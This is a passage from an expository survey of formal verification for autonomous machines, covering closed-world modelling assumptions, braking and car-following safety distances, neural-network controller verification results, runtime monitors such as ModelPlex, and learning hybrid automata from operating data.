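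Saying more requires knowing how often a failed assumption leads to harm. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* calls an assumption sufficient if the proof succeeds with it, and safety-relevant if the system is unlikely to stay safe when the assumption fails. If the model is safety-relevant up to a bound $e_1$ and the assumption up to $e_2$, the chance of staying safe after a violation is at most $e_1 + e_2$. If the bounds were 0.05 and 0.1, at most 15% of violations would end safely, so a violation would be a warning worth acting on. But estimating these bounds requires a record of past violations, which does not exist for a kind of event nobody has thought of yet.

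## Why autonomous machines strain the assumption

The risk of assuming that a model contains every relevant event depends on the machine and where it works. The operator of a railway crossing knows how fast the trains go and when the next one is due, whereas a delivery robot on a pavement may encounter almost anything.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by an IEEE working group, distinguishes autonomous machines from automated ones. An autonomous machine decides for itself how to reach its goals, with little human intervention, in a complex and unpredictable environment. A robot in an assembly plant may also work alone, and even intelligently, but the paper classes it as automated because engineers control the conditions around it so strictly that they can predict its decisions.

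They trace the difficulty of verifying autonomous machines to uncertainty and context. They worry most about "unknown unknowns", which designers neither anticipate nor understand. Designers can't model these, so they have to rely on expectations. Those are least reliable when someone uses the machine in a setting it was not designed for, when the setting changes over time, or when the machine itself changes the setting.

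Context means the legal, ethical and social circumstances that help decide whether an action is right. In a hybrid automaton, context mostly affects the bad set. For a care robot, a modeller can write down "the arm presses on the patient with more than 50 newtons" much more easily than "the robot talked the patient into a treatment she had declined".

The paper is a consensus statement by people from industry, universities and government, and it reports no experiments. Its journal version is *Open-world verification* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). An IEEE guide to verifying autonomous systems has been slow to arrive. In June 2026, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the draft was approaching completion after six years.

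### Limiting where the machine may work

Car makers deal with unpredictable surroundings partly by restricting them. An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, such as certain regions, kinds of road, weather and times of day. Restricting the system to this domain makes the second premise of the safety argument, that every behaviour of the machine corresponds to a run of the model, easier to defend, because it has to hold only under those conditions.

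An operational design domain limits the operating conditions but doesn't list what can happen within them. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes the usual design procedure as closed-world. Engineers define the task and the operational design domain, list the known hazards, put a safety margin around each, and design a controller that respects the margins. His example of what upsets this procedure is the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board ridden standing up.

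Suppose the braking car from the earlier sections misclassifies the rider as a pedestrian, who is assumed to approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second. When the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the formula then gives a safe distance of 21.4 metres. If the rider is actually approaching at 8 metres per second, the safe distance is $17.35 + 8 \times 2.7 \approx 39$ metres. The road, the weather and the time of day may all be within the operational design domain, so checking those conditions would not reveal the error.

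Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a machine that has left its operating conditions from one whose model misdescribes them. They also note that roads are fairly structured, whereas homes vary in other ways, so a household robot needs a different version of the concept of operating conditions.

### Other road users

The most obvious source of unlisted events is other people. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, formalise a policy for following another car, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye had proposed. Leaving aside a small fixed minimum, the car behind must keep a distance of

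$$v\rho + \frac{A}{2}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + A\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\rho$ its response time, $A$ its greatest acceleration and $b$ its braking power. The first three terms are the braking car's condition for accelerating. The last is the distance in which the car in front, travelling at $v_f$, stops if it brakes as hard as the policy allows, at $b_f$.

With the usual numbers, a front car that also travels at 10 metres per second, and $b_f = 8$, the distance is $17.35 - 6.25 = 11.1$ metres. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the car behind needs up to 17.35 metres to stop but has only 11.1. If it was accelerating, it hits the front car at 7.9 metres per second.

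The policy deals with such cases by changing the claim to one about blame. A car that follows it may still be in a collision, but will not be to blame for it. Roohi and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition of blame. They leave open the harder question of whether every collision has someone to blame, and challenge others to answer it by automatic proof. None of the ten programs they compared in 2018 could express the problem, partly because none allowed for a car that sees the others with a delay.

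### Unfamiliar places

A model usually contains a map, and a proof about one map need not hold for another. In one of the Verse scenarios, Li and colleagues have a car change lanes to avoid slower traffic on three straight lanes, and their tool proves that it always keeps a safe distance from two other cars. They then change one line of code to replace the map with one of three curved lanes, and the tool reports that the car can come too close to another after moving left. This could be a false alarm because the reachable sets are overapproximations, but the tool has not proved that the car is safe on the new map.

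In that case the engineers had the second map, but often they don't. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven case studies, including a drone that inspects underground mines. The drone has no satellite positioning underground and may lose its radio signal, so its engineers concentrated on making sure it could retrace its path and land. This handles the loss of signal whatever the cause, as long as the way back is still open.

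Another of the case studies concerns a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The team checked 20 requirements, including that the arm must avoid collisions and touch the target in the right place. Some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical testbed.

### The machine's own choices

An autonomous machine can also create a danger by solving a problem in a way that its designers did not consider. In a small example from Verse, one of three drones moves up or down when another is ahead of it, while the other two do not react. The user asks the tool to check that the drones stay at least a metre apart and that none enters a forbidden block of airspace. The drones always stay far enough apart, but the drone that reacts enters the forbidden block when it dodges downwards.

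The analysis finds this only because the user included the block in the bad set. Otherwise, the tool would report the same manoeuvre as safe.

A modeller can sometimes cover a robot's choices without predicting them. The proof about the ground robot in the section on invariants holds for every combination of speed and curve that passes a test. This works because the robot chooses only speeds and curves, and a few physical limits bound them. A robot that plans its own sequences of actions may do something of a different kind, such as wedging open a fire door to get its trolley through. This changes the building for everyone in it, and a model of the robot's motion has no variable for it.

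### Learning after deployment

A safety proof covers a particular controller, so it may no longer hold if the controller keeps learning, even if the surroundings stay the same. Suppose the braking car learns that its passengers like brisk starts and raises its acceleration from 2 to 3 metres per second squared, while its guard for accelerating still requires only 17.35 metres to the obstacle. If it accelerates from that distance, after half a second it has covered 5.4 metres and reached 11.5 metres per second. It now needs 13.2 metres to stop but has only 12.0, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second.

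Users can change a machine too. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, whose occupants can give it new behaviours by combining existing actions. In a hybrid automaton, each new behaviour may add transitions that were not in the verified model. The researchers therefore also provided verification support for these additions.

Leahy and colleagues suggest that a machine should judge for itself how far such changes have weakened its original verification and, for example, warn its users that it has become less reliable. More ambitiously, it might verify itself again by running new simulations or tests. Someone would then have to verify the part of the machine that does this.

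### Errors of perception

A guard in the model tests the true state, or the true state with some error, while a guard in the machine tests the output of its sensors and software. In Verse's introductory example, a car starts to change lanes when the car ahead is between 6 and 8 metres away. Verse can account for a sensor error of up to half a metre by letting the lane change start anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 metres.

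That handles errors of a limited size. But software that recognises objects in camera images can also miss another car, in which case the guard never holds and the autonomous car doesn't change lanes. Or it can report a car on an empty road and cause a pointless swerve. Neither error is a small deviation from the truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor model does not fully capture the situation-dependent errors of learned perception or the effects of lighting and weather.

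Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show how much a simple requirement involves. The machine has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry it out. Each step needs its own kind of formal description. Verifying any one step may be feasible, but combining the results into a claim about the whole machine is hard.

### What to do when the model no longer fits

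An autonomous machine has to respond to an unlisted event, whatever its source. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have become weaker. A runtime monitor can detect this, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

Each of these responses needs its own safety argument. Stopping is usually safest for the braking car, but not on a railway crossing. A proof that the car can always fall back on stopping therefore also assumes that the car is never anywhere it mustn't stop.

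### What published proofs assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 to see how much of this researchers write down. (This is not the Li who works on Verse.) Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems during operation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* reports that they contained 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

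They express the relation between the two in a formula. Let $w$ be the real system, $e$ the conditions it meets in operation, $m$ the model, and $x$ whatever the engineers used offline, such as training data. Let $u$ stand for all four together. Then

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \,\wedge\, (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee $\hat{G}$ and the assumption $A$ holds, then the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee $G$. For example, $A$ might be that the data a robot receives in operation come from the same distribution as its training data.

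This is the two-premise argument with $A$ as the second premise. In practice, $A$ is usually a list of conditions that somebody wrote down, and the list may be incomplete. The list for the water tank, for example, had no condition about buckets.

They first marked the sentences that state a guarantee or an assumption, using cues such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", and tried to write each assumption as a formula. They left out statements that nothing could refute, such as the claim that the environment behaves reasonably. Then they sorted the assumptions under 14 tags, revising the tags until they fitted every case. An assumption could have several tags, so the 423 assumptions received 637 in total. Finally, they grouped the tags into four categories.

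| What the assumption concerns | Share of the 637 tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling: how the model simplifies the system and how well it fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints: the environment, other agents, people, faults, outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physical: motion, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The environment and other agents account for 7.1% of the tags, and fixed outside tools such as simulators for 10.0%. That leaves 1.9%, or about 12 tags, for human behaviour and faults together. The braking car and the gas burner in the previous section failed on these two subjects.

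The small share seems to reflect omission rather than some other way of handling these matters. Perception assumptions appear less often with safety claims than with claims about performance or feasibility, although missed obstacles and misread lanes are known causes of unsafe behaviour. Such an assumption can be easy to state. In one of the papers, the safety proof holds as long as at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing.

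These percentages are rough. People assigned the tags by hand, and a second coder checked only 10 to 20% of them. The largest tag, for properties of the chosen model, makes up 35.5% of the total and may include assumptions that belong under sensing or perception. The survey left out research on how people interact with machines, which lowers the figure for human behaviour. It also covers published research, which may differ from what companies write down about the machines they sell. A survey also can't show how many kinds of events nobody thought of, because there are no sentences about them to tag.

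### Neural networks as controllers

Many autonomous machines use neural networks, and verification has made real progress with those that act as controllers. Such a network takes in numbers that describe the state, such as distance and speed, and returns a command. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

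To verify the machine, a program repeats two steps for each control period:

1. It passes the set of possible states through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a set that contains every command the network could give.
2. It computes a flowpipe for the period, with the command held constant, and so obtains the set of possible states at the next decision.

The weighted sums are matrix multiplications, which a zonotope handles exactly, but the bends need approximation. If the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, its output always lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. The program replaces the neuron with this band, which adds an uncertainty of 0.75.

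A verification program also has to track how commands depend on states. Suppose a cart is between 1 and 2 metres from its target, and every half second a controller sets its velocity to minus its position. Each decision halves the distance, so after the first one the cart is between 0.5 and 1 metre away. A program that keeps only the range of positions and the range of velocities must allow for a cart at 1 metre with the command meant for 2 metres, so it computes a range from 0 to 1.5 metres. The computed range widens by half with every decision. After ten decisions it is about 58 metres wide, while the true range is about a millimetre wide.

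The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of July 2026, when four programs attempted 12 problems. The table shows how long each program took to prove the required property on some of the problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
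|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no result | not proved |
| The same, trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor rising to a set height, 12 variables | 33 s | 3,466 s | no result | not proved |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 227 s, for a smaller initial set | not proved | no result | no result |
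| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | no result | not proved |

The second and third rows cover two networks of the same size and task. Training the second network on whole sets of states instead of single points made it up to 180 times quicker to verify. The cart controller acts 50 times a second, so a 10-second check involves 500 passes through the network, and the approximation errors build up. The docking problem remains unsolved. Its simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set blows up.

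The problems were the same as in 2025, and with few exceptions the programs could solve the same ones. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The result can also depend on how a program models the controller. On a pendulum problem, three programs modeled a controller that makes a decision every 0.05 seconds and proved it correct. immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a violation.

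These proofs are about the network's behaviour in a closed world. In the first problem, the car in front only slows down, with a command of −2 metres per second squared. The theorem doesn't cover the case where that car crashes and stops dead. The car behind might then have only 79 metres to stop, and would have to brake at almost 6 metres per second squared from the first instant.

In another problem, nine networks advise a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft, which flies at a constant height. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, but some of the programs can't analyze them all. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the two aircraft stay a safe distance apart, assuming the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but finds that they come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

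The results also don't cover learned perception. The competition's networks receive exact positions, speeds and angles from the model. The largest of them has 12 inputs, while a colour image with a million pixels contains three million numbers. A bigger computer would not be enough, because the first step has to start from a set. For a camera, that would be the set of all images that could arise when the car is in a given state, in any light and weather and with anything in view, and no differential equation describes that set.

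Researchers can verify a perception network by itself, for instance by proving that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. In one of Farrell and colleagues' case studies, a team verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and aspects of the complete control loop for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. But a proof that an answer is stable does not show that it is right, and a network can be consistently wrong about an object absent from its training data.

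### Verifying decisions instead of the world

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues object altogether to using hybrid automata for autonomous machines. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, they argue that a hybrid automaton models a system's software and physical surroundings together, which scales badly as decisions get more complex.

The states that a system can reach in one location depend on how it got there, so it is hard to analyse the decision-making separately, and changing one part can mean repeating the whole analysis. A linear hybrid automaton also allows only simple conditions, so logical reasoning becomes a long series of locations and jumps in which nothing physical happens. Modellers often avoid this by letting the automaton choose freely among all the outcomes of a decision, but the analysis then raises false alarms about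 choices that the real software would have rejected.

Their alternative concerns only the part of the software that decides, which they call the agent. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, and so never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. In symbols, $\Box\,\neg \mathit{bad}$ becomes $\Box\, \mathbf{B}\,\neg \mathit{bad}$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". A program explores the agent's actual code with every possible combination of incoming perceptions. For a robot that searches collapsed buildings, one property of this kind is

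$$\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{found\_human} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{is\_free} \vee \mathbf{I}\,\mathit{make\_free}).$$

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually ($\Diamond$) it either believes the person is free or intends ($\mathbf{I}$) to free them.

Checking the robot's decisions under every combination of its perceptions requires no model of the rubble, and so no list of what the rubble can do. But the guarantee covers only the robot's decisions, not their effects, as Dennis and colleagues say. A robot that wrongly believes a square is empty can leave a survivor there without violating the property. The closed-world assumption also remains, but it now applies to the list of perceptions. If the robot has no perception for a gas leak, no combination will include one.

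Verse, a scenario tool, reduces the problem of scale by building only the part of the automaton that the vehicles reach. The user writes each vehicle's decision logic as ordinary Python code. For two cars changing lanes on a three-lane road, Li and colleagues report that Verse visited 5 locations, while the complete product automaton has 11,025 locations and 122,580 transitions. JuliaReach took 43 times as long on the complete automaton. Users can also move the same decision code to a new map, and in some cases run it on a real vehicle, so the model is closer to the software than Dennis and colleagues feared.

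Verse gives up precision to run this fast. For four cars braking in a line, it could guarantee a gap of only 4.3 metres when the true minimum is at least 11.5. The decisions in these scenarios are also simple, since a car only chooses whether to keep or change its lane. The reply is therefore convincing for traffic, but it leaves open the case of complex reasoning, such as a robot working out how to free a trapped person.

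It also leaves the surroundings as closed as before. The other vehicles in a scenario either follow the same avoidance rule or keep to a fixed track at constant speed, and no tool can explore a vehicle that the user did not include. The method of Dennis and colleagues makes such assumptions easier to find. They complain that assumptions about the real world tend to be hidden deep inside a hybrid model, where its users and even the people who built it may not notice them. In their method, an engineer first verifies the agent with no restriction on the pattern of perceptions, and then adds each assumption about the environment, such as that the driver never presses both pedals at once, as a separate formula.

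## Ways to weaken the assumption or watch it

Once an engineer has written an assumption about the environment as a separate formula, she can replace it with a weaker one or have a program check it while the machine runs. She can also require less of the machine or correct the model with data from its operation, but each of these four remedies depends on an assumption of its own.

### Predicting everything that others may legally do

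A planner for a self-driving car usually predicts the most likely path of every other road user and steers around it. Its plan is safe only if everybody behaves as predicted. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, predict a whole set of motions instead. For each road user, their program computes a reachable set for the next few seconds that includes every motion within four limits:

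- The road user's acceleration never exceeds a fixed rate. In their tests the rate is 8 metres per second squared for vehicles and 0.6 for pedestrians.
- It never drives backwards in its lane.
- It stops speeding up at a set top speed.
- It never changes into a lane for the opposite direction.

The program does this on the road because nobody can analyse every traffic situation in advance. Pek and colleagues use 63 variables to describe a situation with ten other vehicles and five lanes. If each variable can take 20 values, there are $20^{63}$, or about $10^{82}$, possible situations.

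In each planning cycle, the program goes through four steps:

1. It computes the regions that the other road users could occupy.
2. It takes the first part of the path that the car's planner proposes and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It checks that the region the car may occupy along this combined path never overlaps the other regions.
4. If the check succeeds, the car follows the path. If no path passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which it has kept in memory.

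The car therefore always has a verified fallback, whatever its planner proposes, so nobody has to verify the planner. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes the driving decisions and a reachability analysis checks them.

All this must finish before the next control decision, which usually leaves 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). The prediction must also cover only a short time, because the regions grow quickly. If the only constraint is an acceleration limit of 8 metres per second squared, a vehicle could be 36 metres from its expected position after three seconds, and the regions for a few such vehicles would block the whole road.

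Traffic rules make the regions smaller. The program can delete places where a car may not legally be, but this leaves places that a car could reach only by breaking a rule on the way. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives a method that removes those too, so the self-driving car has more room to find a safe path.

The resulting guarantee is conditional. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested the approach on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, guarantees safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours in its model. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the guarantee "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within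 the traffic rules.

If a road user breaks one of the limits, Pek and colleagues' program drops that limit for that road user alone and predicts a larger region for them from then on. But it verified the stored manoeuvre under the old limits, so the guarantee does not cover that manoeuvre once a limit is broken.

Suppose the braking car from the earlier sections is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 13 metres from a pedestrian who stands 2 metres to the side of its path. If he accelerates at 0.6 metres per second squared, he reaches the path in 2.6 seconds. A car 5 metres long will be past him in 1.8 seconds, so it may drive on. If he runs, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, he reaches the path in 1.2 seconds. If the car starts braking half a second after he moves, it has 8 metres left and needs 10 to stop, so it hits him at about 4.5 metres per second.

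Limits on motion cover many causes at once, as the burner's one-second condition does. But the program computes regions only for road users that the sensors have detected, so a crate still on the back of a lorry has no region of its own.

### How strict the limits should be

Mobileye's car-following policy, described in the previous section, has a limit of the same kind, $b_f$, which is the hardest braking that the car behind expects from the car in front. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which proposed the policy, discusses how to choose $b_f$.

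In the earlier example, with both cars at 10 metres per second and $b_f = 8$, the safe distance was 11.1 metres. If the front car has better brakes and slows by 10 metres per second every second, it stops in 5 metres instead of 6.25. The car behind may then hit it at 3.5 metres per second. Raising $b_f$ to 10 prevents this collision and increases the safe distance to 12.35 metres. With no limit on $b_f$, the safe distance is 17.35 metres, as if the car in front were already standing still.

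Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that last option because it would keep traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the limits, since these define what a driver may assume about other people. If everyone stayed within the limits and responded to danger as the policy requires, there would be no accidents.

They also explain why they do not aim for a car that is safe whatever other cars do. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it, and to avoid ever being in that position it would have to stay parked.

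### Asking only that a moving machine hits nothing

The second remedy is to prove a weaker claim. Passive safety, introduced with the ground robot, means only that there is no contact while the machine is moving. The claim is still true if a cyclist rides into a parked car, so a stationary machine satisfies it with no assumptions about its surroundings. For a moving robot, Mitsch and colleagues assume only that obstacles have a top speed $V$.

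This does not help with the crate that lands 12 metres ahead just after the car has decided to accelerate. The car is still moving when it hits the crate, so the collision also violates passive safety. In Mitsch and colleagues' model, obstacles can only move at speeds up to $V$ between two decisions, so no run includes an obstacle that suddenly appears between them.

A modeller can cover some appearing obstacles by treating the edge of every hidden area as a pedestrian who may step out. For our car and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the distance that passive safety requires before accelerating is

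$$0.1v^2 + v + 1.4 \text{ metres}.$$

When the car is 12 metres from a parked van and cannot see the far side, it may accelerate only if its speed is below 6.4 metres per second. This includes the hidden pedestrian among the obstacles in the proof, but the car has to slow down for every parked van. To cover crates in the same way, the modeller would have to treat the road around every loaded lorry as occupied.

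More frequent decisions also help. If the car decides every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5, it can stop within 11.4 metres even when it has just started to accelerate, so it misses the crate. It would still hit a crate that landed 8 metres ahead, and would be moving at 5.8 metres per second when it did. Any moving car will hit an obstacle that appears close enough in front of it, as the dilemma about appearing obstacles implies.

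### Deriving a monitor from the model

An engineer can leave the model and the claim unchanged and add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the machine and its surroundings behave as the model allows. The hard part is finding the right condition to check.

Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the safety claim itself catches a violation too late, since the monitor reports an overflow only once the tank is overflowing. Monitoring the inductive invariant isn't enough either. For the tank, the invariant is the same condition as the safety claim, and the invariant proof no longer applies once the system is outside the invariant.

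Their method, ModelPlex, checks whether the model can explain what has just happened. At every decision the monitor compares the previous measurements $x$ with the present ones $x^+$. The model can explain the change if some run of one control round, $\alpha$, leads from the first to the second. In differential dynamic logic this is the formula

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\, (x = x^+).$$

A small computer on board cannot evaluate that quickly, because $\alpha$ contains free choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex therefore simplifies the formula in a theorem prover before the machine runs, until only arithmetic is left. For the tank that holds $m$ litres, whose controller chooses a flow $f$ at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the result is

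$$-1 \leq f^+ \leq \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad x \geq 0, \quad x^+ \geq 0, \qquad 0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $t^+$ is the time since the last decision. The prover guarantees that these conditions imply the formula above. As long as they hold in every round, the real history is a run of the model, and the safety theorem applies to it.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 6, the flow is 0.5 litres per second, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 second. After a second the level should be 6.5 litres. If someone has meanwhile emptied a 2-litre bucket into the tank, the sensor shows 8.5. The second condition fails, and the controller can start draining the tank. The model contains nothing about buckets, and the monitor doesn't need it to. It compares effects, so it can react to an event that nobody thought of. (A real monitor has to allow some slack, because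 no sensor shows exactly 6.5.)

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which act at different moments:

| Monitor | When it acts | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | before a command takes effect | the verified controller could have given this command |
| Prediction monitor | before a command takes effect | the next state will be safe even if the physics deviates from the model by a given amount |
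| Model monitor | at the next measurement | the model can explain the change since the last one |

The controller monitor lets engineers use an unverified controller, since a safe default replaces any command that fails the check. The prediction monitor compensates for the model monitor's late detection. If the tank contains 9 litres, the model permits a flow of 1 litre per second. If rain could add as much as 0.2 litres per second, the level could reach 10.2 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects any flow above 0.8 litres per second.

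Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the method in *VeriPhy* (2018), which uses three theorem provers to carry the safety theorem from the model down to the code that runs on the machine. They tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The safety guarantee still depends on whether the model of the physical surroundings is accurate, and the monitors check that during operation.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex to test driving software. It formalises the Mobileye policy as a hybrid system, proves it safe in KeYmaera X, and derives monitors that compare driving behaviour with the verified model.

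### Why a monitor can be too late

The model monitor detects the 2-litre bucket in time because the tank has room for the extra water. If the bucket holds 10 litres, the tank overflows before the next measurement, so the monitor's alarm is correct but too late.

The crate is a similar case. The model monitor detects it only at the next decision, when the car can no longer stop in time. A prediction monitor could act earlier only if it had a limit on how suddenly obstacles may appear. Without one, it would reject every command except the one to stand still. When the deviation from the model has no known bound, Mitsch and Platzer offer the earliest possible response to a detected deviation but don't guarantee that it will be enough.

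*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors that measure the state only approximately. It includes a related theorem that, within the model, the system can recover from a departure from the model's physics if the fallback takes over as the departure begins. A monitor that takes a measurement every half second may trigger the fallback half a second too late.

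The other weakness is the fallback, which the monitor does not choose. ModelPlex uses an action that was proved safe, but the proof holds only for the model, which has just failed to match the system's behavior.

Suppose the car is 12 metres from an obstacle at 10 metres per second and starts to brake, but its brakes are worn and deliver 3 metres per second squared instead of the modelled 5. Half a second later its speed is 8.5 metres per second instead of the predicted 7.5, so the monitor raises the alarm. The verified fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, so it still hits the obstacle at 5.3 metres per second. Swerving might have avoided the collision, but the model doesn't include steering.

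### Monitoring the assumptions about other agents

Engineers can also monitor one assumption directly. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, modelled a delivery robot and its obstacles as timed automata and proved passive safety on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 units of speed. In their example, the true limit is at first 0.15, so the assumption holds. When the limit later rises to 0.25, the monitor detects this and the robot enters a state from which it can brake without a collision.

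The robot learns that obstacles can exceed the assumed speed only when it meets one that does, so whether it stops in time depends on its safety margin. It starts braking when the remaining distance just covers what it and an obstacle at the assumed speed will travel while it stops, plus a buffer that Aniculaesei and colleagues determined by experiment. If braking takes 2 seconds, an obstacle moving at 0.25 units per second instead of the assumed 0.2 travels 0.1 units further than expected. A buffer smaller than that means a collision.

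If people write an assumption separately for a proof and for a monitor, the two versions can end up different. Ferrando and colleagues prevent this by writing the environment model once, in a notation called trace expressions, and generating both the model for the proof and the monitor from it. In their cruise control simulation, the monitor logged an error that identified the broken assumption when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

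They see two uses for the alarm. During testing, a violation shows the developers a situation they had not foreseen, so they can revise the assumption and prove the program again. After deployment, the alarm should pass control to a person or a fail-safe system, or trigger reasoning about whether the car is still safe. Their paper does not supply any of these responses. The alarm also comes at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, when the danger begins.

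In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) wants a program that analyses the machine and finds the weakest assumptions that guarantee its safety, that it can check with little computation while it runs, and that give early warning by ceasing to hold well before the machine becomes unsafe.

His example is a self-driving car at 20 metres per second that needs 40 metres to stop, passing a line of slow cars in the next lane. Each slow car would have to move about a metre sideways to get in its way. The self-driving car is safe if the nearest one drifts sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the second at less than 0.5, a lower limit because the second has more time to drift across. The rest are beyond the stopping distance. The self-driving car's laser scanner can check both speeds every few milliseconds.

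Earlier warning comes with more false alarms. If the nearest car suddenly swerves at 1 metre per second, the assumption fails and the danger arises at almost the same moment. An engineer could set the alarm at 0.3 metres per second to get more warning, but it would then also go off more often when drivers merely wander in their lane.

Seshia distinguishes uncertainty about numbers, about how the known objects behave, and about which objects and variables exist. The last is the closed-world problem. In his example he avoids it by restating the safety property to cover only the objects that the sensors detect, and only for the next two seconds. If the scanner sees everything in the scene, as he assumes, the restated property implies the original one for those two seconds.

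### Learning the model from operating data

A monitor's alarms show that a model is wrong, and operating data can help correct it. In *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta build a hybrid automaton from recordings of a machine in use. Their example is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and pumps insulin. Its control program has three modes: a low constant dose, a high constant dose, and a dose that depends on the glucose level.

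The program cuts the recordings wherever the behaviour changes, groups similar pieces into modes, and fits differential equations to each mode. It finds the guards from where the switches happen in the data. If the resulting automaton matches the one the manufacturer certified, the old safety analysis still holds. If the two differ, for instance in a guard or in the number of modes, the program computes the reachable states of the new automaton. In one scenario this revealed a clear safety violation.

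The comparison matters because people's bodies change with exercise, meals and stress, and the manufacturer can't reproduce all these changes beforehand. It can also expose deception, and Lamrani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. Their method assumes that the recordings contain no noise and that the manufacturer supplies a reference model.

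Conformance testing is a simpler, related approach that checks recordings of a system against its specification and reports a pass or a failure. Lamrani and colleagues prefer to learn an automaton because a failure report alone gives engineers little help in finding the cause. They add that it is hard to guarantee how closely a machine conforms, even for simple linear systems.

One counterexample in the data can refute a closed-world assumption, but data can never prove it. A finite recording that contains no falling crate fits both a model without falling crates and a model in which crates fall once a century.

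More data reduce the doubt slowly. Suppose a dangerous event happens on average once in 10,000 hours, independently from hour to hour. The chance of not seeing it in $n$ hours is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n,$$

which is 37% after 10,000 hours and still 5% after 30,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a general version of this argument against proving cars safe by mileage. To show that a car causes less than one death in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles.

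They add that the data depend on the car that collected them. If a software change makes the car confuse other drivers with odd behavior, the old recordings contain no examples of how those drivers react. A simulator built from those recordings may be accurate for the old software but wrong for the new. Hours of driving are also not independent of one another, so a summer's recordings contain little information about ice.

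### World models for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches to proving safety for AI systems in general, including ones with far more varied tasks than driving. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In a hybrid automaton, the three parts correspond to the environment model, the bad set and the proof methods.

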